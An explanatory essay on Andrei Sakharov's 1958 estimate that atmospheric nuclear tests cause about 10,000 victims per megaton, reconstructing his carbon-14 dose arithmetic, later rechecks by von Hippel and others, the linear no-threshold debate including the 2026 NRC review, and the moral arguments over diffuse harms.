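# Sakharov's 1958 estimate of the deaths caused by nuclear test fallout

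## How Sakharov got from one megaton to ten thousand victims

In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, published in June 1958, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated that nuclear tests in the atmosphere would harm the health of about 10,000 people per megaton over thousands of years. A megaton is the energy of one million tons of TNT. Sakharov was then 37 and a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs. He had joined the weapons program in 1948, contributed key ideas, and become a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at 32, but hardly anyone outside the program knew his name. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022), calls the paper Sakharov's first public expression of concern about his weapons work. Sakharov is now better known for his later human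 rights campaigning.

Fallout is the radioactive material that comes back down after a nuclear explosion. In the 1950s, the public worried mostly about fission products, the fragments left when uranium or plutonium nuclei split. A bomb that explodes at ground level throws up soil or coral, and much of the radioactive debris lands within a few hundred miles. But as Time's *science measured fall out* explained, a large bomb that explodes high in the air sends most of its radioactivity into the stratosphere as extremely fine particles, which sink slowly and settle thinly.

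Physicists of the time measured radiation dose in roentgens. For the radiation discussed here, one roentgen is about one rad, the dose that deposits 100 ergs of energy in a gram of tissue, and 100 rads make about one sievert, the modern unit. Sakharov put a lethal dose at about 600 roentgens and the natural dose at 10 roentgens over a 60-year life. He wrote that at the 1958 rate of testing, nobody would get more than one roentgen from the tests. He was estimating the effects of billions of people each getting some fraction of a roentgen.

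### The clean bomb and Leipunskii's reply

A hydrogen bomb draws part of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which leaves no fission products. A bomb that ran almost wholly on fusion should therefore produce very little fallout of the usual kind, and in the 1950s such a weapon was called a clean bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission (1957) announced in May of that year that progress in its laboratories had convinced it that large nuclear weapons need not bring a widespread fallout hazard. Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of hydrogen bombs, argued to President Eisenhower that further tests would yield virtually clean weapons, and von Hippel credits this argument with turning Eisenhower against a test ban. On 26 June 1957, shortly after a meeting with Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. (The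 remark appears in *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, part of the source notes to Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of the American bomb designers.) The claim persisted into the following spring, when Eisenhower (1958), in *The President's News Conference*, announced a plan to have United Nations observers watch a large explosion with reduced fallout in the Pacific.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought it "a stupid thing to discuss clean atomic weapons", according to the White House's *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957). In December 1957, *Harmful effects of the radioactivity from explosion of pure hydrogen bombs*, by the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii, gave a physical reason for this view. Fusion releases neutrons as well as energy. Nitrogen in the air captures them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, half of which decays in about 5,700 years (Sakharov used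 5,570). It is chemically nearly identical to ordinary carbon, so it passes from carbon dioxide into plants and from food into every human tissue.

Leipunskii compared 10 megatons from an ordinary fission bomb with 10 megatons from a pure fusion bomb that burns deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fission bomb spreads strontium-90, cesium-137 and some carbon-14, while the fusion bomb spreads carbon-14 and tritium. Over all time, the decay of the fusion bomb's products releases about three times as much energy as the decay of the fission bomb's products, but the dose to human tissue and the number of victims are about the same. He concluded that the pure fusion bomb could not be called less harmful to the world's population.

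Leipunskii thanked Sakharov for discussing the question with him. Sakharov, who had an official request to write against the clean bomb, listed Leipunskii's article as the first reference in his own paper and extended the calculation considerably.

### From neutrons to a dose

Sakharov began by calculating the number of neutrons left over per megaton. When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it releases about 180 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and leaves about 1.5 spare neutrons, or one per 120 MeV. Splitting 60 kilograms of uranium or plutonium releases one megaton of energy and leaves 2.25 × 10²⁶ spare neutrons.

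For the fusion bomb, Sakharov chose a design that burns lithium-6 deuteride, a solid compound of deuterium and a light form of lithium. A neutron splits a lithium nucleus and makes tritium, which then fuses with deuterium and releases another neutron. These two reactions yield 22 MeV per cycle and leave the number of neutrons unchanged, but slower reactions between deuterium nuclei add about 0.2 neutrons per cycle, or one neutron per 110 MeV. That is nearly the fission figure, so he used 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons per megaton for every type of bomb, including the common type in which fusion neutrons split a uranium shell. This was a cautious choice because, as he noted, a liquid deuterium bomb would release many more neutrons for the same energy.

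To estimate how much of a test's carbon-14 decays inside human bodies, Sakharov used the carbon-14 that cosmic rays have always made in the upper air by the same reaction. This meant he didn't have to model how carbon-14 from a test drifts down, dissolves in the sea, and passes in and out of plants and animals over thousands of years.

Sakharov calculated how many decays per gram of carbon each new carbon-14 nucleus accounts for by dividing the natural decay rate by the natural production rate. Similarly, if a hospital admits 20 patients a day, year after year, and serves them 100 meals a day, the average patient must eat five meals over the whole stay. We can work this out without knowing how long patients stay or on which days they eat. In Sakharov's calculation, the admissions are neutrons and the meals are decays in one gram of carbon. Cosmic rays produce about 2.6 neutrons per second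 over each square centimeter of the Earth's surface, which has an area of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters. In each gram of the carbon that circulates among air, water and living things, 0.25 carbon-14 nuclei decay per second. Dividing this decay rate by the neutron production rate for the whole Earth gives 2 × 10⁻²⁰ decays per gram of carbon for each nucleus formed, summed over all time.

This works for a single burst because the carbon-14 decaying today is a mixture of nuclei produced in every past year. The contributions from all those years add up to what one year's production will contribute over its whole existence. The steady natural source can therefore be used to find the total effect of a single burst. Sakharov made the same argument using linear equations, where the response to a single burst is called a Green's function. The argument requires that bomb carbon moves through the environment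 as natural carbon does, and that the Earth's geochemistry stays roughly the same for several thousand years. He stated the second condition as an assumption.

The method gives the total harm but not when it occurs. Sakharov used a rougher argument to estimate the timing. If carbon-14 mixes quickly and leaves the circulating pool only slowly, the harm should fall off exponentially with a time constant of 8,000 years, the average lifetime of a carbon-14 nucleus. On this curve, more than a third of the harm would still lie ahead after 8,000 years, although readers sometimes take that figure as the date when the harm ends.

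Multiplying 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons by 2 × 10⁻²⁰ gives 4.5 × 10⁶ decays in each gram of carbon per megaton. Each decay throws out an electron, and after subtracting the two-thirds of the energy that a neutrino carries away Sakharov was left with about 0.05 MeV, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ erg. Carbon makes up about 18 percent of the body by weight. So the energy left in a gram of tissue is

0.18 × (4.5 × 10⁶) × (8 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻² erg,

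or about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen. Sakharov printed 7.0 × 10⁻² erg, then 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgen, and used the last number from there on. Sakharov's Russian text has the same figures, so the translator is not to blame. Whatever the cause, it raises the final answer by some 15 percent, which is small next to the uncertainties still to come.

This dose is what a person would accumulate by living until all the carbon had decayed, so no one ever receives it. Someone born soon after the explosion who lived for 60 years would get less than one percent of it, about six millionths of a roentgen per megaton, compared with 10 roentgens from natural radiation. The number of victims is large only because so many people are exposed.

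### From a dose to victims

Sakharov converted doses into cases of illness by assuming a nonthreshold effect, meaning that the probability of harm is proportional to the dose, however small. Under this assumption, the expected number of cases does not depend on how the radiation is distributed among people or over centuries. It equals the collective dose (the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, including people not yet born) multiplied by the dose-effect coefficient (the number of cases expected per person per unit of dose).

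He derived the coefficient for hereditary disease from three numbers. About 2 percent of births, he wrote, involve a hereditary disease that mutations cause; his examples were schizophrenia, hemophilia and diabetes. About 5 percent of mutations come from natural radiation. And natural radiation gives a person 10 roentgens over 60 years. Hence

0.02 × 0.05 / 10 = 10⁻⁴ cases per roentgen.

This is the hospital argument again, since today's hereditary disease is the accumulated result of mutations in many earlier generations. Its result also depends on the lifetime chosen. The editor of the 1990 English reprint remarked that 30 years would be better than 60, because the relevant dose is the one people receive before they have children. Using 30 years would halve the 10 roentgens and double the coefficient.

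For the other effects Sakharov had much less to go on.

| Effect | Cases per roentgen | Sakharov's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hereditary disease | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | The calculation above |
| Cancer and leukemia | 1–2 × 10⁻⁴ | Assumed similar to the hereditary figure; leukemia among radiologists gave 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ over 30 years |
| Premature aging and death | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Radiologists, with an average dose of probably no more than 1,000 roentgens, lived five years less than other people |
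| Weaker immunity | No figure | Possible, without experimental proof |
| Mutations in viruses and bacteria | About the same as hereditary disease | Plausibility; he pointed to diphtheria and influenza |

Sakharov included cancer by analogy with chemical carcinogens. Experiments had shown that the effects of different carcinogens add up, and he saw no reason why the reactive molecules that radiation creates in tissue should behave differently. The aging figure, 10⁻⁴ per roentgen, is odder. A loss of five years over 1,000 roentgens is 0.005 years per roentgen, which becomes 10⁻⁴ only when divided by a lifetime of about 50 years. If Sakharov did this, a "case" in that row is a total of about 50 lost years, spread in small amounts across many people.

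Sakharov wrote that adding up all the effects would give 6 × 10⁻⁴ per roentgen, six times the figure for hereditary effects alone. To allow for "vagueness", he used half that sum, 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is three times the hereditary figure.

The last input was the number of people. Sakharov expected an average of 30 billion over the life of the carbon, about twelve times the population of his day, and argued that advances in science could make the Earth productive enough to feed them. For hereditary disease alone the result is

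(3 × 10¹⁰) × (10⁻⁴) × (7.5 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 2,200 victims per megaton.

Tripling gives 6,600, the total for carbon-14.

Sakharov added the harm from strontium and cesium to that from carbon-14. Using Leipunskii's data, he put the strontium dose to bone at 1 to 1.5 × 10⁻² roentgen per megaton, more than ten times the carbon-14 dose. But strontium reaches only the 2.5 billion people of the time (a factor of 1/12) and only the skeleton (for which he took 1/3), so it does about half as much harm as carbon-14. Cesium on the ground adds roughly another tenth. He rounded the two together to half the carbon-14 effect, or 3,300 victims in his own generation and the next. The total is about 10,000 victims per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons he supposed the nuclear powers had already exploded.

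Carbon-14 dominates this total largely because Sakharov assumed a population of 30 billion. If the population had stayed at its 1958 level, carbon-14 would account for about 550 victims per megaton, and strontium and cesium would make up a much larger share of the total. Von Hippel found that Sakharov's high population figure and low cancer coefficient roughly offset each other when compared with modern values.

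A perfectly clean bomb of Sakharov's type, one with no fission products, would still harm 6,600 of the 10,000 victims, or about two-thirds. Leipunskii had found no reduction in harm, but his bomb burned deuterium and tritium directly, a process in which every reaction releases a neutron and there is no lithium to absorb it. Sakharov wrote that there was "absolutely no ground" for the claims of the clean bomb's promoters. His numbers support a slightly weaker conclusion, because the 3,300 victims a clean bomb would spare make up nearly all of those who would fall ill within two generations. The people it would still harm come later, so Teller had a point about people then living but not about their descendants.

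Sakharov called 500,000 a conservative estimate. He wrote that he could not exclude that the total was already approaching one million and that each further year of testing added 200,000 to 300,000. He did not show how he got these higher figures, saying only that a fuller count of isotopes and effects would raise the total. They match what the full 6 × 10⁻⁴ per roentgen would give, which is 20,000 victims per megaton, for 50 megatons of past tests and 10 to 15 megatons a year. His figure for past tests was also too low. According to United Nations data that von Hippel cites, they came to about 95 megatons by the end of 1957, which gives 950,000 victims even at 10,000 per megaton.

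Leipunskii (1958) made a similar estimate in the same months. In *Radioactive dangers from continuous atomic bomb testing*, he calculated that each year of testing at 11 megatons would add 44,000 people with hereditary disease and 29,000 cases of leukemia. The total is 73,000 a year, compared with 110,000 at Sakharov's rate of 10,000 per megaton. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because the two men discussed the problem together and Sakharov took his strontium and cesium figures from Leipunskii.

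### Victims and deaths

In the Russian paper, Sakharov counted victims (*zhertvy*) and losses (*poteri*), though people often quote his result as 10,000 deaths per megaton. A victim is someone who suffers a hereditary disease, a cancer or another serious effect, and not every victim dies of it. His list includes diabetes and schizophrenia. About half of the cancers would be fatal, according to the US National Academies' 2006 figures, which von Hippel reports.

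The English version blurs the distinction between victims and deaths in one place, where it translates a Russian phrase meaning humanity's losses as "loss of human life". But Sakharov was not strict about it himself. In the same paper he wrote of the "suffering and death" of hundreds of thousands and of the lives that ending tests would save. In his memoirs he dropped the distinction and wrote that each megaton "costs the lives of 10,000 people" (quoted in sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*). The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* likewise gives the carbon-14 figure as 6,600 deaths. The number of deaths among Sakharov's 10,000 victims must be below 10,000, but he did not calculate it in the paper.

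## Whether tiny radiation doses can be added up into deaths

Sakharov could turn less than a thousandth of a roentgen into thousands of victims only because he assumed that radiation harm has no threshold. Today's name for this assumption is the linear no-threshold model. If people receive doses d₁, d₂ and so on, and k is the dose-effect coefficient, the expected number of cases is

k × d₁ + k × d₂ + … = k × (d₁ + d₂ + …),

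or the coefficient times the collective dose. With Sakharov's 3 × 10⁻⁴ cases per roentgen, a dose of 100 roentgens to each of 100 people gives three cases, and so does a dose of 0.01 roentgen to each of a million people. The million can all be alive together or live at different times over 8,000 years.

The assumption that harm is proportional to dose looked safest for heredity. Sakharov wrote that a single ionization is enough to change a gene irreversibly, so the number of changed genes should be exactly proportional to the dose, however small. Cells do repair much of the damage, but if they mend nine breaks out of ten at every dose, the harm is a tenth as large and still proportional. Proportionality fails only if repair works better when there is less damage.

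Whether a threshold would eliminate the deaths Sakharov counted depends on where it lies, because the dose from bomb carbon adds to the 10 roentgens that everyone receives from nature over a lifetime. If harm began only above 20 roentgens, the extra dose would hurt almost nobody, apart from people whom medical X-rays or unusually radioactive surroundings had already taken past 20. If harm began above 5 roentgens, everybody would already be past the threshold, and the extra dose would still do harm in proportion to its size. Sakharov's estimate therefore requires only that the line relating dose to harm have roughly the slope he assumed near the natural dose, even if it isn't straight all the way down to zero. If the slope there is half of what he assumed, the estimated number of deaths also halves.

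### The estimates of 1958

Opponents of testing and the agency that ran the American tests both used this arithmetic in 1958. The chemist Linus Pauling, a leading opponent, estimated in Science that November that the carbon-14 from 30 megatons would cause 55,000 births with gross physical or mental defects, 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns, according to von Hippel. John Totter and two colleagues at the US Atomic Energy Commission made a similar calculation at the same time.

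Pauling (1959) compared the commission's estimates with his own in a talk to Caltech alumni, scaling his own figures up to 150 megatons, his estimate of all tests so far. The commission's scientists expected 100,000 children with gross defects, and Pauling expected 275,000. They expected 380,000 stillbirths and childhood deaths, compared with his 850,000, and 900,000 embryonic and newborn deaths, compared with his 2,125,000. Some of the categories overlap. Pauling summed up the result as about one million damaged human beings by the commission's estimate and about two million by his own.

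The commission's estimate works out to about 670 gross defects per megaton, and Pauling's to about 1,800. Sakharov's figure was 2,200 cases of hereditary disease per megaton from carbon-14. These figures are fairly close, but all three were calculated by assuming that harm is proportional to dose, so their agreement is not evidence that it is. The choice of which harms to count made more difference to the totals. Sakharov left out lost embryos, which make up most of Pauling's total.

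Pauling's talk also gives a sense of how thinly the harm is spread. He assumed that radiation causes about 10 percent of hereditary defects (Sakharov assumed 5 percent) and that carbon-14 supplies about one percent of natural radiation. Natural carbon-14 would then account for six of the roughly 6,000 children born each year with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism. Von Hippel puts the lasting increase in carbon-14 from all the tests at about 2 percent. By Pauling's reasoning, that increase would cause about one extra case of achondroplasia every eight years if the world had as many births each year as in 1959.

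Experiments on mice soon lowered the genetic estimates. In December 1958 W. L. Russell and colleagues reported that radiation given slowly caused fewer mutations than the same dose given quickly, and people receive the dose from bomb carbon very slowly. In a letter, Pauling (1962) accepted part of this correction and halved the coefficients he had taken from the geneticist James Crow. He decided against dividing them by four because he thought the mouse results needed verification. He also gave his carbon-14 results for two future populations, one with 100 million births a year, the number at the time, and one with 300 million.

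The count is much smaller still if it stops after one generation. A review by Sutow and Conard (1965) cites an estimate of 100 cases from fallout in the next generation, with a range of 20 to 500, and 10 from carbon-14. At the accompanying risk of one in a million per child, 100 cases would mean about 100 million children, so the estimate can't cover the whole world. The low carbon-14 figure still shows why carbon-14 seemed unimportant to people who looked one generation ahead.

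### Von Hippel's two checks

Von Hippel has checked Sakharov's estimate twice, first in a 1990 appendix to the English reprint of Sakharov's paper and again in 2022. Both times he took the doses from the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) and the risks from the US National Academies. The table compares the inputs for carbon-14 alone. Collective dose is in person-sieverts. One sievert to one person and a thousandth of a sievert to each of a thousand people both equal one person-sievert.

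| Carbon-14 only | Sakharov, 1958 | 1990 check | 2022 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future population | 30 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Collective dose per megaton, in person-sieverts | 225,000 | 50,000 | 59,000 |
| Serious effects per person-sievert | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.05–0.20 |
| Serious effects per megaton | 6,600 | 10,000 | 3,000–12,000 |

In 1990 von Hippel found Sakharov's collective dose about four times too high and his coefficient about six times too low. By 2022 UNSCEAR had cut its estimate of the total yield of atmospheric tests from 545 to 440 megatons, which raises the dose per megaton in the last column. Von Hippel multiplied a collective dose of 26 million person-sieverts by the 2006 cancer risks and got 1.3 to 5.2 million serious effects from all atmospheric tests. Scaling up Sakharov's 330,000 carbon-14 victims from 50 megatons to 440 gives about 3 million, which is within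 that range.

This agreement is weak evidence that Sakharov's inputs were right, because his errors cancel. He assumed three times as many people as UNSCEAR later did and a dose per person about one and a half times as large, but his cancer coefficient was too low by a factor similar to those two combined. With UNSCEAR's population of 10 billion, his total would have fallen below the modern range.

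Von Hippel's 2022 article also makes Sakharov's coefficient look closer to the Academies' than it is. It gives Sakharov's as 0.06 effects per sievert, at the lower end of the Academies' range of 0.05 to 0.20. But 0.06 is the sum of the effects Sakharov listed, and he halved it before calculating the number of victims. The 3 million is therefore based on 0.03, which is below the range. With 0.06, the scaled total would be about 6 million, somewhat above von Hippel's upper figure.

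Hereditary disease made up a third of Sakharov's coefficient, but cancer now accounts for nearly all of the count. The Academies' 2006 report puts the risk of hereditary disease at 0.3 to 0.47 percent per sievert in the first generation, against 5 to 20 percent for cancer. It also notes that nobody has demonstrated hereditary harm from radiation in the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the best-studied population, though that doesn't prove the harm is zero. Sakharov's guess about premature aging has some support, since the same report found that deaths from heart disease, stroke and several other illnesses increase with dose.

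UNSCEAR adds about 4 million person-sieverts for fission products and 0.2 million for plutonium and americium to the carbon-14 dose, for a total of about 30 million. If about half of the resulting cancers are fatal, the estimate is 0.75 to 3 million deaths, or roughly 1,700 to 6,900 per megaton. But UNSCEAR expects 90 percent of the carbon-14 dose to come after 2050, and nobody knows what share of cancers will be fatal then, though von Hippel points out that survival has been improving.

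Both Sakharov and UNSCEAR left out the carbon from fossil fuels. It contains no carbon-14, so burning it dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and each gram of human tissue holds less of it. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by 30 percent between 1958 and 2020, which cuts the present dose by about a quarter. Over thousands of years the reduction will probably be much smaller, because the added carbon gradually passes into the sea. The figures in Sakharov's paper imply a pool of exchanging carbon of about 42,000 billion tons, most of it in the sea, and the several hundred billion tons that people have burned so far would dilute it by only a percent or two.

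### Objections to adding up tiny doses

Two international bodies discourage this kind of multiplication. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow in setting dose limits, advised in 2007 against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. UNSCEAR gave similar advice in 2012 for added doses no larger than natural background. Von Hippel did exactly this kind of calculation, though he used UNSCEAR's own figure for the collective dose.

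Part of the reason is statistical. Among atomic bomb survivors, the risk of solid cancer (any cancer other than blood cancers such as leukemia) is proportional to dose down to about 10 rads. Below that, chance variation and small biases hide any effect. According to the ICRP passage on this point, which appears in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, epidemiology alone generally cannot show whether a few hundredths of a sievert raise the risk of cancer.

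The dose from bomb carbon is far smaller still. If UNSCEAR's total is spread out along Sakharov's decay curve, a person living around the year 3000 receives about 20 millionths of a sievert over 60 years. A single flight across the United States gives 35 millionths (Pappas 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). At five cancer deaths per hundred person-sieverts, near the middle of the modern range, the bomb carbon raises that person's chance of dying of cancer by one in a million, from a baseline of about 20 percent. A study would need some 600 billion people to distinguish that rise from random variation, even if nothing else about their lives differed.

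Regulators chose the linear model for its caution. In 1977 the ICRP warned that the true risk at low doses might be lower than the model implies. A cautious model is useful for setting limits, but a death toll calculated from it may well be too high. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds that the margin of error in the risk estimate at very low doses includes zero.

In reply, von Hippel grants that nobody will ever detect these cancers in the statistics, but adds that the people who get them will suffer no less. Whether the deaths can be detected does not affect how many there are. If the world's population stays at 10 billion while the carbon-14 lasts, about 200 billion people will die of cancer in that time. Two million extra deaths would be one in 100,000 of these, too few for any study to detect. A margin of error that includes zero also includes values above the straight line. Someone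 who thinks a threshold above background is as likely as no threshold should halve the estimate, but would still expect hundreds of thousands of deaths. The advice of the ICRP and UNSCEAR is a good reason not to present 3 million as a prediction, but it does not justify putting the toll at zero.

Regulators still use collective dose to decide how much to spend on protection. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the American proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit on spending. A person-rem is a hundredth of a person-sievert. At five deaths per hundred person-sieverts, the limit therefore comes to about $10 million for each death avoided, which makes sense only if small doses, added together, do cause deaths.

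### The newest evidence and the American review

The most relevant evidence comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Like people exposed to bomb carbon, these workers received their doses slowly and on top of natural radiation, so the study measures the added risk per unit of dose under roughly the conditions that Sakharov's estimate covers. The researchers linked the dosimeter records of 308,297 workers to death registers. According to the review *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*, the death rate from solid cancers rose by 47 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 18 to 79 percent. A gray is 100 rads, or about one sievert here. Since about 20 percent of people die of solid cancers anyway, this is very roughly nine extra deaths per hundred person-sieverts, toward the top of the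 Academies' range.

*Low-Dose Ionizing Radiation and Thyroid Diseases and Functional Modifications in Exposed Workers*, a review, notes that a later update, published in the BMJ in 2023, still found solid-cancer deaths rising with dose. When the researchers looked only at workers who had received less than 0.1 gray, the estimated slope roughly doubled, though it also became more uncertain. A threshold in that range would have lowered the slope.

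Smoking could distort results like these if workers with higher doses also smoked more. The earlier analysis found a slope for lung cancer of 0.56 per gray, not far above the 0.47 for all solid cancers, which is some evidence against this. The remaining gap in dose is a harder problem. Even a worker with a hundredth of a gray has had about 500 times what bomb carbon will give a person around the year 3000. Natural radiation narrows this gap, as described earlier, because the worker's dose and the dose from bomb carbon are both added to one that everyone already receives. But nobody has measured the effect of an addition as small as bomb carbon's.

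Critics of the linear model rely more on cell biology. The 2024 review *Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* argues that very few publications show harm at low doses, and that most of those infer a risk from markers such as broken DNA strands. Cells may normally break their own DNA when they switch genes on and off, so more breaks do not necessarily mean more disease. This is a fair objection to studies of markers, but it does not apply to INWORKS, which counted deaths.

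In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model, which he said lacked a "sound scientific basis", and to consider fixed dose limits in its place. In 2021 the commission had rejected three petitions to abandon the model. The petitions relied heavily on hormesis, the idea that low doses are good for people. In its July 2026 proposal the commission kept the model, finding that no alternative both had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the commission also rejected a fixed dose below which radiation would count as categorically safe, because the evidence doesn't support one.

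The commission proposes to drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which it says has often led to costly efforts to reduce trivial doses. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists see no technical basis for the change. In late July the commission expected to finish the rule within months, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026).

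The commission's own risk figure provides another check on the toll. Pappas reports that the commission calculates that an extra thousandth of a sievert every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 to 20.35 percent. Over a 70-year life, that is five deaths per hundred person-sieverts. Multiplying UNSCEAR's collective dose by this rate gives about 1.3 million deaths from carbon-14 and 1.5 million from all the fallout. The total for all the fallout is about 3,400 deaths per megaton, roughly a third of the 10,000 that people often attribute to Sakharov.

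## The moral argument about victims no one can identify

Near the end of his 1958 paper, Sakharov asked what moral and political conclusions followed from his figures, and he answered in about a page. He also wrote a companion article for general readers, *The Radioactive Danger of Nuclear Tests*. In his memoirs, which sakharov.space quotes, he called the work on the paper an important stage in forming his views on the morality of testing. He never set out the argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

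1. Every test in the atmosphere adds victims.
2. A victim counts the same whether near or far away, living or not yet born.
3. It is no excuse that the victims are a small share of all the people who fall ill or die.
4. The victims gain nothing from the tests, and no court can punish anyone for harming them, because nobody can trace a particular death to a test.
5. So the people who carry out tests are responsible for the victims and should stop.

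The claim that every test adds victims depends on the argument for adding up tiny doses. In the popular article, excerpts of which the Sakharov Center has posted in Russian, Sakharov told readers flatly that even the smallest doses are dangerous. Even someone who is only half convinced of this needs a good reason to go ahead with a test.

### Cigarettes, cosmic rays and two days of life

The physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter made the opposing case to lay readers the same year in *Our Nuclear Future* (1958). They put the fallout dose to bone at about 0.003 roentgen a year in the northern United States, where fallout was heaviest. Cosmic rays give 0.035 roentgen a year at sea level and 0.05 in Denver. Moving from the coast to Denver therefore adds five times as much radiation as fallout does, and nobody worries about that. Leukemia and bone cancer were rarer in Denver than in New Orleans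 or San Francisco, though Teller and Latter granted that the cities differ in many other ways.

They also compared dangers by the average loss of life expectancy, using the statistics of a Dr. Hardin Jones.

| Danger | Average loss of life |
|---|---|
| Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day | 9 years |
| Remaining unmarried | 5 years |
| Being 10 percent overweight | 1.5 years |
| Car accidents | 1 year |
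| One roentgen of radiation | 5 to 10 days |
| Fallout, over a lifetime at the level of the time | 1 to 2 days |

By this measure, they wrote, fallout was as dangerous as being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months.

This is a good reason for any one person not to fear fallout, but it doesn't settle what a government may do, because testing bombs exposes everybody at once. One to two days lost by each of the 2.5 billion people then alive adds up to 7 to 14 million years of life, equivalent to 100,000 to 200,000 people dying at birth instead of at 70. The true total would be lower because most people got less fallout than Americans in the north, but even a fifth of this estimate would exceed a million years. Teller and Latter treated heredity the same way. They calculated that the tests raised the mutation rate by about 0.1 percent and saw no serious reason for worry.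 If 2 percent of births involve hereditary disease, as Sakharov assumed, and there are 100 million births a year, an increase of 0.1 percent would eventually mean 2,000 more affected children every year.

Sakharov answered the comparison with cosmic rays without naming Teller and Latter. He replied that the tests add hundreds of thousands of victims, including people in neutral countries and future generations, to existing suffering. He pointed out that the two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the death rate of the twentieth century, and that nobody thinks this makes war normal.

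Percentages matter for deciding what to work on first. A health ministry with a fixed budget should probably spend it on reducing smoking before reducing fallout. But ending tests would not have taken money from the campaign against smoking, and a person who causes a small share of the world's deaths is still responsible for causing them.

### Car accidents and crimes without punishment

Defenders of testing also compared fallout to cars, which kill people but hardly anyone wants to ban. Sakharov rejected the analogy because cars raise living standards, and because accidents happen only in individual cases, through the carelessness of people who are legally responsible. He argued that the suffering from a test, by contrast, follows inevitably from each explosion.

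Road deaths were as predictable as the fallout deaths in Sakharov's paper, so the difference in inevitability is weaker than he thought. Nobody can predict which driver will crash, but roughly 35,000 Americans died on the roads every year in the 1950s, and anyone who built cars or highways could expect about as many the next year. His point about living standards is better. People who drive accept some of the risk and get most of the benefit, while a farmer in a neutral country, or a child born in the year 4000, has no say in a test and gets little or nothing from it.

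Sakharov thought the whole moral problem lay in two facts, that the crime cannot be punished and that future generations are defenseless against it. Teller and Latter had used the first to reassure people. They allowed that past tests might cause 10,000 cases of leukemia and bone cancer in the next 30 years, but said that about six million people would die of those diseases anyway, and that no statistical method could tell 6,000,000 from 6,010,000. Sakharov concluded instead that because no victim can ever be matched to a culprit, the law does nothing to deter the culprit, and the only protection left is for those who test to stop.

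It is better to read Sakharov's point about the lack of punishment as an explanation of why the ordinary remedies fail and why a ban has to come first. The lack of punishment does not make the act wrong, just as a murder is no worse because the police fail to solve it. Governments can sometimes compensate people without tracing causes. In 1990 the US Congress set up payments for people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site and later developed certain cancers, without requiring them to prove that fallout was to blame. But such payments can help only people who live near a test and within reach of the government that carried it out, which leaves out most of the victims of carbon-14.

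The argument also doesn't settle how to divide the responsibility. A test involves political leaders, officers, engineers and physicists, and a physicist who refuses to take part can usually be replaced. Sakharov went on designing weapons but did not use this as an excuse. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that his position "compelled me to feel my own responsibility".

### A risk of one in 600 million

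A person who is born soon after a one-megaton test and lives for 60 years gets about 5.6 millionths of a roentgen from its carbon-14. At Sakharov's 3 × 10⁻⁴ cases of serious harm per roentgen, the added risk is

(5.6 × 10⁻⁶) × (3 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 1 in 600 million. This is close to the risk of dying while driving 200 meters on American roads today. By Teller and Latter's conversion, the dose costs the average person two to five seconds of life.

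The dose rate falls gradually, but the total dose is the same as if the rate stayed at its first level for 8,000 years and then dropped to zero. Over that time, a constant population of 30 billion, with each person living 60 years, would include four trillion people. Multiplying that number by each person's risk of death, 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, gives Sakharov's 6,600 deaths, apart from rounding. The lost seconds of life add up to between 300,000 and 600,000 years.

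(The early risk is really about ten times higher. Sakharov's curve puts only about one percent of the dose from the tests before 2050, compared with UNSCEAR's 10 percent, because new carbon-14 spends time in the air and in plants before the deep sea takes most of it up.)

To judge whether risks this small can add up to a grave wrong, philosophers have mostly considered harms that are too small to notice. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagined 100 hungry bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one bowl. Before the second, the bandits begin to have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go hungry again, but this time no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover thought the second raid was just as bad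 as the first. He argued that if it takes 100 similar acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm. He limited this principle to harms that come in degrees, because an act can be harmless if nothing happens below a definite threshold.

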